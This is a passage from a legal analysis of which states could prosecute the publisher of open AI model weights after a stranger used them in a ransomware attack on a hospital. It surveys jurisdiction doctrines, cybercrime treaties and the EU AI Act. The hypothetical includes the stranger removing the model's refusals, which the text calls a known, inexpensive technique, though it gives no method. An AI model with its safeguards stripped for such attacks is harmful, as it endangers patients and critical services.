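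If D followed the 2014 ruling, a release offence that did not require a harmful result would not reach Lin. D's legislature could add that requirement, for example by punishing a release that leads to a serious attack. It could also declare that the offence covers releases abroad, but D would then be relying on the effects principle and could expect protests from A.

### Blocking, targeting and substantial effect

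French courts addressed availability at about the same time as German courts, in *LICRA v. Yahoo*. Two anti-racism groups sued the American company because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, in violation of French law. In November 2000 a Paris judge gave Yahoo three months to make the auctions inaccessible from France and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. Yahoo had objected that it could not tell where its visitors were. A panel of experts estimated that the company could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and more if it asked visitors to state their nationality. The judge also noted that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French.

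That case was civil, but a criminal one followed. A Paris criminal court accepted jurisdiction over Yahoo's former chief executive, Timothy Koogle, then acquitted him in 2003. Yahoo sued in the United States, where a federal judge declared the civil orders unenforceable because they conflicted with freedom of speech. In 2006 an appeals court dismissed the suit without settling that point. By then Yahoo had withdrawn most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide.

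The Paris order rests on the assumption that a publisher can avoid harm in a country by blocking its residents' access. That assumption holds for auction pages, because the offence was showing them to people in France, but not for weights. If Lin had asked the host to refuse every download from D, the stranger in C would still have obtained the model and could still have attacked the hospital.

Other courts ask whether the publisher aimed at the country. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), a pair of consumer cases, the European Court of Justice held that a trader does not direct business at a country merely by having a website that people there can open. It told judges to look at signs such as the language, currency, telephone numbers and spending on advertising to foreign customers. English criminal courts instead ask whether a substantial measure of the activities took place in England.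 On that basis, the Court of Appeal in *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010) upheld the convictions of two men in England who had posted racist material on a server in California.

Lin would have a strong defense under any of these tests. An upload with documentation in English and no customers in D is not aimed at D, and Lin acted only in A. A company that sold support contracts to hospitals in D, or advertised the model there, would be easier to reach. But these facts are a strange basis for liability for a ransomware attack, since the attacker would have picked the same target whether or not the publisher had a sales office nearby. A test of substantial effect has the opposite fault, because it bases jurisdiction on where the harm occurs, and a criminal whom Lin has never met decides that. Requiring both a substantial effect and some aim at the country would exclude most general-purpose models.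 This result seems right for a release that was lawful in A, but it leaves D without a remedy against a publisher who was equally reckless toward every country.

### The American procedure

American judges decide how far a federal criminal law reaches mainly by looking at what Congress wrote. If D is the United States, a court there would work through four steps.

1. Has Congress clearly extended the statute to conduct abroad? Judges presume that it has not. A reference to foreign commerce is too general, as the summary of *Abitron v. Hetronic* on FindLaw confirms. If the indication is clear, the court goes straight to step three.
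2. If the indication is missing, what is the statute's "focus", and did the conduct relevant to that focus happen in the United States? If so, the case is a domestic one and can proceed. If not, the charge fails.
3. Do the facts fit the limits that Congress set on the statute's foreign reach?
4. Would a trial violate the accused's constitutional right to due process?

The Supreme Court developed the second step over several cases. In *Morrison* (2010), it decided that the securities law at issue focused on purchases and sales rather than on the deception behind them, so the sale had to take place in the United States (Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*). In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court set out the two questions in order and applied them to the racketeering statute. That statute's provision for private suits focuses on injury, so the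 claimant had to prove an injury in the United States (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct*).

In *Abitron* (2023), a domestic focus was no longer enough, and the Supreme Court required conduct in the United States by five votes to four. An Austrian company had put an American firm's trademarks on remote controls for construction equipment, and a jury had awarded the American firm about $96 million, according to Justia's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023). The Court set the judgment aside, holding that confusion among American customers could not suffice by itself. This weakens the position of a prosecutor whose only link to the United States is harm there.

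These were civil cases, but judges apply the same steps to crimes. Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Holds that Federal Destruction of Property Statute Is Not Extraterritorial* describes one ruling that a charge could not reach conduct abroad. *Morrison's flawed "focus" test* points out that the focus test matters most in criminal law because most federal crimes have no stated geographic limits. Prosecutors sometimes rely instead on *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which allowed an exception for crimes against the government. *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes* (2018) questions whether that case is still relevant, and the exception would not cover a crime against a private hospital anyway.

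A foreign defendant who acted from abroad can still lose at the second step. Fabio Gasperini, an Italian, allegedly ran software from Italy that took over thousands of computers and made them click on advertisements. According to Orrick's *Criminal Violation of Wire Fraud and “Computer Intrusion” Statutes Based on Conduct* (2017), the judge agreed that the wire fraud statute applied only domestically but found that the scheme was domestic. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Jin Guanghua* likewise treats charges of bank fraud and sanctions evasion as domestic.

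The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is easier to apply to conduct abroad. Since 2001 it has expressly covered computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communications. It plainly covers a hospital's computer inside the country, and it would allow charges against the stranger in C.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a link between a foreign defendant and the United States. The Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, requires a sufficient link, or nexus, so that a trial is not arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. In *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011), the Second Circuit, in New York, found a nexus where arms dealers abroad had agreed to sell weapons that they expected to be used to kill Americans. It held that conduct entirely abroad meets the test if its aim is to harm the United States or its citizens.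 Some other courts have not required a nexus, mainly in cases about drug smuggling at sea. In *Fuld v. PLO* (2025), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts' power over foreign defendants less tightly than the Fourteenth limits state courts' power. That may weaken nexus arguments in criminal trials too. Lin did not aim to harm anyone, so he would have a good defence in courts that require a nexus.

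### Ivanov

*United States v. Ivanov* shows how easily an American court can find jurisdiction when the accused had a specific target. Aleksey Ivanov was in Russia when, according to prosecutors, he obtained the master passwords of Online Information Bureau, a payments company in Vernon, Connecticut. He hinted that somebody might destroy its data and asked for about $10,000 to secure its systems. FBI agents later lured him to the United States, where he argued that American law could not apply to his actions in Russia.

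The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss*, from December 2001, rejects the argument on two grounds. The first is that the harm Ivanov intended and the harm he caused both occurred in the United States. Because the computers were in Vernon, he gained access to them there and took possession of the data there before moving any of it to Russia. The second is that Congress meant the hacking law to apply abroad, a finding the judge based largely on the law's mention of computers used in "interstate or foreign commerce". Ivanov pleaded guilty and received 48 months in prison, according to the United States Attorney's Office's *Russian Man Sentenced for Hacking into Computers in the United States*.

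*Morrison* and *Abitron* have undermined the judge's reading of the statute's commerce language, though the 2001 amendment has largely compensated for that. The harm-based ground holds up better because it places part of Ivanov's own conduct, the access, in Connecticut. It is much weaker against Lin. Ivanov chose the company, broke into its machines and wrote to its staff. The judge quoted an old principle that a man who "willfully puts in motion a force" to take effect in a country must answer there, and publishing a general-purpose model is hard to describe in those terms.

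### The EU's route through the market

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, so the question of where a crime took place does not arise. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity counts, even if the model is free. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository for download as an example. A company in Lin's position would therefore come under the Act. An individual who published a model as a hobby could argue that there was no commercial activity.

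The Act exempts open models from only some of its requirements. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. If the provider is foreign, it also need not appoint a representative in the EU. It must still adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemptions do not cover models that are licensed only for research or that the provider charges for. They also do not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission's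 November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would not change these rules on open models.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. The fine punishes the provider's own failure to meet its duties, so the Commission need not find the stranger or show that Lin expected an attack. If D were an EU member, this would often be the easier case to bring, although the fine could be hard to collect from a publisher with no business in the EU.

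### Where the help was given

Complicity is harder to locate because Lin gave the help in one state and the crime happened in others. Section 9(2) of the German code treats a helper's offence as taking place both where the helper acted and everywhere the main crime took place. Under such a rule, C and D could both prosecute Lin as an accomplice, because the stranger acted in C and the damage occurred in D. A could also prosecute because Lin gave the help there, and under the German version it could do so even if the attack were legal where it was committed.

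Under section 52 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person who assists from abroad can also be guilty in English law if they know or believe that the crime they anticipate might take place at least partly in England or Wales. Any publisher of a capable model must know that this is possible. Prosecutors would still have to prove the belief that section 45 requires, which is harder.

American courts generally give complicity the same territorial reach as the crime that the accused assisted. In *United States v. Ali* (2013), an appeals court applied this approach to a Somali negotiator charged with aiding pirates, although he had spent most of the episode outside the high seas. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), however, the Second Circuit refused to use conspiracy and complicity against a foreigner who was outside the groups that Congress had listed in the foreign-bribery act. JD Supra's *Federal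 Court Rejects DOJ’s Novel and Extraterritorial Effort To Extend FCPA Jurisdiction* notes that the court relied partly on the presumption against extraterritoriality. The hacking law has no such list and applies to "whoever" commits the offence, so *Hoskins* would probably not protect Lin.

The host is in State B, but the publisher and the victim are not. The nearest American precedent concerns ElcomSoft, a Russian company that sold a program for removing the copy protection from electronic books. Whyte (2002), in *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, did not need to decide whether the copyright statute applied abroad, because ElcomSoft had offered the program from a server in the United States, sold it to a customer in California, and received payments through an American entity. The defence had argued, in a brief posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2002), that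 international law did not support applying the statute to foreign conduct, under objective territoriality or otherwise.

Lin has only one of the connections ElcomSoft had, the server in B. Lin took no money in B, and the stranger downloaded the weights in C. If B made it a crime to distribute dangerous models from its territory, a court following the American approach might still accept the case because of the server, while a court following the 2014 German decision would refuse it because Lin was in A. Publishers rarely choose a host for its legal system. They use Hugging Face because everybody else does, so the American approach would give the United States a claim over much of the world's open-model publishing.

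C's claim depends wholly on the stranger's acts, because Lin did nothing there. Without a complicity charge, those acts do not count as Lin's. Under the 2014 ruling, another person's acts, and the place of those acts, count as the accused's own only if the two committed the crime jointly or the accused committed it through that person. Lin and the stranger had no common plan.

Several states could therefore claim jurisdiction over Lin. In *Abstrakte Gefahr als Erfolg im Strafanwendungsrecht*, a commentary on the Töben ruling, Schwarzenegger (2001) makes the general point that each state sets the reach of its own criminal law, so more than one may punish the same act. The Budapest Convention calls on its parties to consult one another, where appropriate, about which of them should prosecute, but it gives no criteria for choosing.

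### The stranger's crime in between

Lin's lawyers would argue that the upload is no longer connected to D because the stranger chose to attack the hospital. For the homicide charge, this argument belongs after jurisdiction has been decided. The Lotus judges declined to examine whether Demons had caused the deaths, because causation was a matter of criminal law and not of jurisdiction. A court in D could likewise hear the case because the patient died in D, and then acquit because a free and deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Lin would by then have spent months or years as a defendant. However, the Lotus judges remarked that the deaths could be regarded as the "direct outcome" of the collision, so they did not need to consider a case in which another person's crime came between the defendant's act and the deaths.

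If Lin is charged with complicity, the stranger's crime connects Lin to D, since accomplices always act through someone else's choice. D's claim to jurisdiction over Lin is as strong as the case that Lin was an accomplice, and it fails if prosecutors cannot prove the required mental state. D's court would probably have to assume at first that the charge was well founded when deciding whether it could hear the case, which would give prosecutors an early advantage.

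The argument is strongest against a release offence that rests on effects alone. American antitrust law, which applies to much foreign conduct only if the effect on US commerce is "direct", offers two possible standards. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the effect was an immediate consequence of the defendant's conduct, while the Second and Seventh Circuits ask only for a reasonably proximate causal connection. Those courts were considering price rises passed along a supply chain. In a January 2026 ruling described by Goldstein, Rudofsky and colleagues, the Ninth Circuit found a sufficient link even though the buyers had bought the parts abroad, and stressed that they had negotiated prices in California.

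By analogy, Lin would win under the Ninth Circuit's standard, since the stranger had to download the model, remove its refusals and choose a victim before anything happened in D. Under the looser standard, prosecutors could argue that the attack was a foreseeable use of the weights, because ransomware attacks on hospitals are common and removing refusals is a known and inexpensive technique. But an attack somewhere was far more foreseeable than an attack in D, and prosecutors relying on effects would have to explain why D in particular should have jurisdiction over Lin.

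## Jurisdiction based on nationality, state security and universal crimes

State E would base a prosecution on passive personality because the patient who died was its national, though Lin could not have known this. State D might also invoke the protective principle, and State A can prosecute Lin as its own national. For a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, any state may claim jurisdiction without a connection to the crime.

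### From the Cutting case to Yunis

The United States opposed passive personality for about a century, beginning with the Cutting case of 1886. A. K. Cutting, an American who edited a newspaper in the Mexican town of Paso del Norte, attacked the character of a Mexican who was about to start a rival paper there. The two men settled the dispute, but Cutting then called his rival a coward in the *El Paso Herald*, across the border in Texas. Mexican police arrested him for libel when he returned, and a court sentenced him to a year's hard labour under a statute covering crimes against Mexicans anywhere in the world.

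As Scher-Zagier (2025) recounts in *Jurisdictional Creep*, Secretary of State Thomas Bayard warned that Mexico could do the same to any American editor who came within its reach. His department also objected that people would have to answer to their own country's law and to an indefinite number of others. The Mexican statute was narrower than these objections suggest, since it covered only acts that were crimes in both countries. Cutting went free after his rival withdrew the complaint, but Mexico did not give up its claim to jurisdiction.

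The issue came up again in the Lotus case, since Turkey's code contained a similar provision on crimes against Turkish nationals. The majority did not rule on the provision because the harm on the Turkish ship gave Turkey jurisdiction anyway. One of the dissenters was John Bassett Moore, who had written the State Department's report on Cutting in 1887. He agreed with the majority about the ship but considered the Turkish provision contrary to international law.

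The American Law Institute rejected passive personality in its restatement of 1965. Terrorist attacks on American travellers then changed the US government's position. In June 1985 Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese citizen, and several other men hijacked a Royal Jordanian airliner in Beirut. They eventually released the passengers and blew up the plane. The hijacking's only connection with the United States was a few American passengers. In 1987 FBI agents posing as drug dealers lured Yunis onto a yacht in the Mediterranean and arrested him in international waters.

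A federal judge accepted jurisdiction in *United States v. Yunis* because some of the victims were American and because any state could prosecute hijackers and hostage-takers. Yunis received a 30-year sentence. On appeal in 1991, he argued that passive personality, or jurisdiction based on the victims' nationality, applies only when the attackers choose their victims for that nationality. The appeals court did not decide the question because Congress had plainly made the conduct a crime, and American judges must apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with customary international law.

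### Passive personality statutes today

Most states now accept passive personality for terrorism and other serious violence, but they disagree about ordinary crimes. France has one of the broadest laws. Article 113-7 of its penal code covers every serious crime, and every lesser offence punishable by imprisonment, if the victim was French at the time, even if the act was not a crime where it took place. France adopted an earlier version in 1975. Scher-Zagier quotes a French justice minister who told parliament in 1989 that the rule was "manifest imperialism". For lesser offences, only a prosecutor can start the case, and only after a complaint from the victim's side or a report from the foreign state. France generally cannot try someone whom a foreign court has already judged for the same acts.

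In 2016 the French parliament extended its jurisdiction further for online crime. If someone uses an electronic network to commit a crime against a person who lives in France, or a company based there, French law treats the crime as committed on French territory. This gives foreign residents the same protection as citizens.

Article 8 of China's criminal law applies to foreigners who commit crimes abroad against China or its citizens, but only if Chinese law sets a minimum sentence of at least three years and the act is also punishable where it took place. The first condition excludes China's offence of helping online crime, which carries at most three years. German law requires the act to be a crime where it took place but sets no minimum sentence. Under the main American statute on the killing of Americans abroad, prosecutors need the Attorney General, or a senior deputy, to certify that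 the killer meant to coerce, intimidate or retaliate against a government or a civilian population.

E's chances against Lin would depend on which of these approaches it had followed. A French-style law would allow a charge of negligent homicide if the patient's family complained and a prosecutor agreed. An American-style law would not, because the stranger wanted money. The double criminality condition in the Chinese and German laws seems to protect Lin if A permits the release, unless a court regards the crime as also committed where the patient died. Most countries punish negligent homicide, so D's law might then satisfy the condition even if A's did not.

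### Article 22 of the two cybercrime treaties

The UN Convention against Cybercrime mentions passive personality, unlike the Budapest Convention, which had 78 parties in February 2025. The UN convention is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories and three ratifications on 4 December 2026, and noted that the United States had not signed. The three ratifications are from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. India, the Netherlands and Norway signed in September 2026. Russia plans to put the convention before its parliament, with reservations, by the end of the year, according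 to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

Both treaties deal with jurisdiction in their Article 22.

| Connection | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, ships and aircraft | Required, though parties may opt out for ships and aircraft | Required |
| The accused is a national | Required if the act is a crime where it took place, or if no state has territorial jurisdiction; parties may opt out | Optional, with no such condition |
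| The victim is a national | Not mentioned | Optional |
| The crime is against the state | Not mentioned | Optional |
| A suspect is present and the state refuses extradition | Required if it refuses because the suspect is its national | The same, and optional for any other suspect |
| Further jurisdiction under domestic law | Allowed | Allowed, subject to general international law |

The UN wording on victims comes from earlier UN treaties on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003). Scher-Zagier found that delegates gave it little attention. They were arguing over which acts to criminalise, and they discussed the jurisdiction chapter in closed meetings alongside the main sessions. An early draft also covered crimes against a state's companies, but delegates removed that clause.

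E therefore could not rely on harm to a hospital company that it regarded as its own. It would have to rely on harm to the patient. Homicide is not one of the convention's offences, most of which concern data, computer systems, fraud or sexual images, so E would have to argue that the stranger's attack on the hospital's computers was also committed "against" the patient. A court might accept that where a patient depended on the machines, but this is not the natural meaning of the word. E could still prosecute the death under its own law, because the convention leaves other domestic jurisdiction in place.

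The treaties also differ on complicity, and a Council of Europe comparison sets their provisions side by side. Budapest requires states to punish people who aid a cybercrime "with intent that such offence be committed". The UN text, as published by the Council of the EU, requires states to punish intentional participation "in any capacity", in accordance with domestic law. Both treaties allow states to punish more than this. But a state that treats conscious risk-taking as intent could more easily present its charge against Lin as an offence under the UN convention, and then ask other parties for the help it promises.

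### Arrest for conduct that is lawful at home

Scher-Zagier argues that the UN article will expose people to arrest for conduct that their own country permits. In one of Scher-Zagier's examples, an American journalist working in the United States finds an unsecured company database and reports that it exposes the personal data of Russian citizens. Russia charges the journalist with illegal access to a computer system and asks Turkey to make an arrest when the journalist passes through Istanbul. Parties to the treaty must give one another "the widest measure" of legal assistance, and they may not refuse it merely because they object to passive personality. They may, but need not, refuse if the conduct is not a crime under their own law. They may also extradite someone for such conduct if their law allows it.

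Lin could be in the same position on holiday in a third state. That state's courts would normally compare E's law with their own and might not consider A's law, so a release that was lawful in A could still lead to extradition. The risk would be greatest if E and the third state had both criminalised unlicensed releases.

The article also predicts that countries that used to object to passive personality, including the United States, will find it harder to protest when another state prosecutes their nationals, because every state that ratifies will have accepted the principle for ordinary crimes. The treaties on organised crime and corruption, which nearly every state has joined, already contain the same clause. Scher-Zagier correctly replies that those treaties cover narrower categories of crime. But in more than twenty years they have not led many states to copy France's law, which suggests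 that the law may change more slowly than the article expects.

The convention contains safeguards. A state's jurisdiction over crimes against its nationals is subject to Article 5, which requires respect for the sovereignty and territorial integrity of other states. Article 6 requires parties to apply the convention consistently with their human rights obligations. Article 21 guarantees a fair trial, and Article 24 requires proportionality when police collect electronic evidence, including on behalf of another state. A party may refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions. The US government said in August 2024 that the convention "cannot prevent" governments from repressing people at home, but that states may not use it to facilitate repression.

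Scher-Zagier regards these safeguards as weak because the states most likely to abuse the treaty would apply the safeguards in their own courts. The convention's text supports this view. Article 24 calls for judicial or other independent review at the domestic level, and Article 21 leaves the definition of crimes and defences to each state. The International Court of Justice could hear a dispute between parties, but all three states that have ratified the convention have opted out of the court's jurisdiction.

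The safeguards would help Lin more in a state with independent courts, where a judge could refuse a request that seemed disproportionate. Even there, a publisher of weights has less protection than a dissident, because the clause on political opinions would not apply to a prosecution over a dead patient. Scher-Zagier proposes that states accept passive personality only for violent acts that every state punishes. This rule would let E prosecute the stranger, if a death caused by ransomware counts as violence. It would exclude a charge based on releasing the weights alone, which most states do not punish.

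### The protective principle

The protective principle covers acts by foreigners abroad that threaten a state's security or its essential functions. The standard examples are spying on the state and counterfeiting its currency, and most lists add forging its passports or visas. The harm need not occur on the state's territory, and the state may act before any harm occurs. In 1985 a federal court in Boston held that the American Espionage Act applied to Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist accused of spying on the United States from Mexico and East Germany.

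States have also used the principle against people who published material abroad. In *Joyce v DPP* (1946), the House of Lords upheld the treason conviction of William Joyce, who had broadcast Nazi propaganda to Britain from Germany. Joyce was an American citizen, but the Lords ruled that he owed Britain allegiance while he held a British passport. In 2019 American prosecutors charged Julian Assange, an Australian, under the Espionage Act for obtaining and publishing secret government files while he was outside the United States. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in June 2024. The American claim relied on the files being the government's own secrets, whereas nobody in D owned Lin's weights.

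D would have to argue that its power grid, water supply and hospitals are essential functions, and that a model able to disable them threatens the state as much as a forger does. That argument is plausible for some models. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and drafts international law, suggested in 2006 that the protective principle might be particularly relevant to new kinds of cybercrime. Scher-Zagier prefers the principle to passive personality because the most severe and widespread attacks worry states most. However, a criminal who extorts money from one hospital does not usually threaten the state, and treating every attack on a public service as a matter of state security would remove the principle's main limit.

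The 1929 convention against counterfeiting requires states to punish people who fraudulently make or obtain articles "peculiarly adapted" to forging money, which covers a plate engraved for printing false banknotes but not an ordinary colour printer. By analogy, D could claim jurisdiction over someone abroad who trained and published a model to attack D's power stations. Its claim would be much weaker against someone who published a general-purpose model that could also be used for such an attack.

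The principle's limits are hard to enforce because each state initially decides for itself what threatens its security. American courts have used the principle to justify prosecuting the crews of foreign drug-smuggling ships on the high seas, a very different offence from espionage. Hong Kong's national security law applies worldwide to offences that include subversion and collusion with foreign forces. If D declared that the release of any advanced model endangered its security, other states could protest and refuse to extradite, but D's own courts might well accept the claim.

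### Nationals who work abroad

States rarely object when another state punishes its own nationals for crimes they commit abroad, but nationality adds little to A's claim against Lin, who uploaded the weights from A. Nationality would matter if Lin had taken a job in B and uploaded the weights there. A could still bring a charge if its law covered nationals abroad, although Lin's employer, colleagues and computers would all be in B.

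AI companies often employ engineers from many countries, so a single release could let several states claim jurisdiction, each over its own nationals. The conditions vary by country. French law covers serious crimes by French citizens anywhere, but lesser offences only if they are also punishable where they took place. China's law covers any crime by a Chinese citizen abroad, although prosecutors may drop a case if the maximum sentence is three years or less. Since 2015, Britain's Computer Misuse Act has covered British nationals who commit its offences abroad, including supplying hacking tools, if the act is also a crime in that country. Under this rule, a British engineer could lawfully help to publish weights in a country that permits the release.

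American law can be stricter. Virgil Griffith, an American who worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum and lived in Singapore, spoke at a blockchain conference in North Korea in 2019 after the State Department denied him permission to travel. His defenders argued that the information he presented was already public. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions law and in 2022 was sentenced to 63 months in prison. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began to require licences for Americans who support advanced chip production in China, wherever they work, and several companies withdrew American staff from Chinese projects. Washington could use similar rules to stop American engineers from working on foreign open-weight models, without claiming jurisdiction over the foreign publisher.

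### Universal jurisdiction and its limits

Piracy is the oldest crime subject to universal jurisdiction. Pirates attack ships on the high seas, outside every state's territory, so without the rule they might escape punishment. Universal jurisdiction usually also covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and probably torture. These crimes mostly take place on some state's territory, and the justification is that they are so grave that they concern every state. The state most closely connected to the crime is also often responsible for it, and so is unlikely to prosecute.

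Lawyers disagree about whether a state may start a universal jurisdiction case while the suspect is abroad. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches in 1998 that had allegedly incited people to kill Tutsis. Yerodia had made the speeches in Congo and was not in Belgium. The International Court of Justice ruled in the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002) that Belgium had violated the minister's immunity. It did not rule on universal jurisdiction, because Congo had dropped its objection on that ground, but several judges discussed it in separate opinions.

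The court's president, Gilbert Guillaume, recognised true universal jurisdiction only for piracy. For other crimes, treaties let a state try a foreigner who is on its territory, and he thought any wider power would risk "judicial chaos". Judges Rosalyn Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal, who had criticised the broad reading of the *Lotus* judgment, nevertheless found no rule against starting a case in the suspect's absence. They required that the crime be among the most heinous, that an independent prosecutor bring the charge, and that the state first offer the case to the suspect's own country. Christine Van den Wyngaert, Belgium's appointee to the bench for the case, dissented and thought Belgium had been free to act. Belgium narrowed its law in 2003 under heavy American pressure.

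Even under the three judges' approach, D would first have to offer the case to A, and it could prosecute only the gravest international crimes, which do not include attacking a hospital for ransom.

Some states nevertheless claim universal jurisdiction over other crimes. Section 6 of the German code applies German law to drug dealing, human trafficking, counterfeiting and the distribution of child abuse images, wherever they take place and whether or not they are crimes there. German law could therefore cover a user in one foreign country who makes abuse images with a downloaded model and shares them, even if nothing happened in Germany. The model's publisher, living in another foreign country, could then be liable as an accessory if they had foreseen and accepted the crime.

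International law provides less support for this claim than for a genocide prosecution. The main treaties on child abuse images base jurisdiction on territory and nationality, and do not provide for universal jurisdiction. German prosecutors may also drop cases about acts committed abroad, and they have little reason to pursue a foreign publisher who has no connection with Germany. But a publisher who later moves to Germany, or changes planes in Frankfurt, would have to rely on prosecutors choosing to drop the case.

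### Duties to prosecute or extradite

Under some treaties, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors, whatever the suspect's nationality. The 1970 Hague Convention on hijacking set the pattern for the 1984 torture convention and the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings. The duty is enforceable, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had breached the torture convention by failing to submit the case of Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, to its prosecutors.

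Lawyers often call this universal jurisdiction, but it depends on a treaty. In *United States v. Yousef* (2003), Ramzi Yousef had planted a bomb on a Philippine airliner flying from Manila to Tokyo. The appeals court held that terrorism was not a universal crime under customary law, partly because states had never agreed on a definition. It upheld jurisdiction over that bombing under the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against aircraft.

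The treaties on chemical and biological weapons impose weaker duties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to prohibit the weapons on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also requires parties to extend their criminal laws to their own nationals abroad. Neither treaty obliges a state to prosecute or extradite a foreigner who made such a weapon elsewhere. Researchers at Harvard and Sussex universities drafted a convention that would create this duty, but states have not adopted it. The convention on terrorist bombings imposes a similar duty for attacks with toxic chemicals or biological agents.

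In the UN cybercrime convention, the duty to prosecute covers only a state's own nationals, and only if the state refuses to extradite them because of their nationality. The Budapest Convention also imposes the duty on a state that refuses extradition because it considers that it has jurisdiction itself. As Scher-Zagier reads it, Russia's 2021 draft of the UN convention would have required a state to extradite or prosecute anyone whom another party accused of a crime against its nationals. If states had accepted that clause, any party that Lin visited would have had to act on E's accusation.

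### Whether publishing a model could be a universal crime

No treaty or general practice of states makes releasing a dangerous model a universal crime, though a government might claim that it is one in order to prosecute a publisher with no connection to it. D could put the release on a list like Germany's, but other states would not have to accept the claim. The weapons treaties impose no general duty to prosecute a foreigner who made a biological weapon abroad, so publishing software that might help somebody make one can hardly be a universal crime already.

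The claim that Lin was an accomplice to a universal crime has more support in past cases. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The gas had lawful uses, so the case depended on whether Tesch knew that the SS was using it to kill people. The court found that he did, and he and his deputy were hanged. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical used in mustard gas, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the genocidal intent. In 2021 French judges placed executives of Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture over the company's sale of surveillance technology to Libya.

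All of these suppliers dealt with the government or agency that went on to commit the crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal required an accomplice to know that the help would assist the crime, and the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that the help be given for the purpose of facilitating it. Lin knew nothing about the stranger and so meets neither standard. The main crime must also be one that any state may prosecute. If the stranger were a soldier who deliberately disabled a hospital in a war, the attack could be a war crime, and Lin would be at greater legal risk in states where consciously taking a risk can be enough for complicity. Germany applies its general rules on accessories to international crimes, although its prosecutors may drop the case if neither the suspect nor the crime has a link to Germany. A publisher who knew that an army had used earlier weights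 to attack hospitals, and then released a stronger model without new safeguards, would have good reason to fear prosecution.

States could settle the question by treaty, as they did for hijacking. A committee set up by the UN General Assembly is considering a protocol to the cybercrime convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes submissions in which Russia proposed offences involving the criminal use of AI, and China proposed liability for technical service providers who "should have known" of criminal use. Article 22 might apply to a new offence of this kind, since the protocols to the UN organised crime treaty apply that treaty's provisions to their own offences. E could then rely on passive personality by agreement. The rule would bind only the states that joined, and would not be truly universal unless it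 also required them to prosecute or extradite every suspect they found.

### Each state's claim against Lin

The table combines these bases with the territorial claims, and assumes that the stranger acted for money in peacetime.

| State | Possible bases against Lin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A, Lin's own state | Territoriality; active nationality | The release may be lawful there |
| B, the host's state | Territoriality, if use of a server there is enough | Lin acted in A, and the harm occurred in D |
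| C, the stranger's state | Territoriality, through complicity in the stranger's acts | Prosecutors must prove Lin's mental state |
| D, the hospital's state | Objective territoriality; effects principle; protective principle, if the attack threatens the state | The stranger's choice came between the upload and the harm, and one hospital attack rarely threatens a state |
| E, the patient's state | Passive personality | Many states limit it to terrorism or serious violence, and the death may not count as a crime by Lin |
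| Any other state | Universal jurisdiction | Neither the release nor the attack is a universal crime |

A has the strongest claim to jurisdiction but perhaps the least reason to use it. D has the most reason to prosecute, and E would probably act only if D did not.

A trial in one of these states might not prevent a trial in another. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids a second trial for the same offence, but the UN Human Rights Committee has interpreted this as barring only a second trial in the same state. Most European countries respect one another's final judgments under the Schengen rules, and French law limits second trials when France relies on the victim's nationality. Many other states have no such limits, so an acquittal in A might not stop D or E from charging Lin over the same upload.

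## Publication as an export, from cryptography to model weights

Under export law, a state can prosecute a publisher for transferring the file itself. A state that controls an item claims authority over it wherever it goes, so prosecutors need to show only a transfer without the required licence, not a victim at home or complicity in someone else's crime. American officials applied this law to published software in the 1990s, when encryption programs counted as munitions. They investigated a programmer whose work had spread abroad and defended three lawsuits over whether source code is speech. The government then relaxed its rules, and no court gave a final ruling on whether the old ones were constitutional.

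### How export control works

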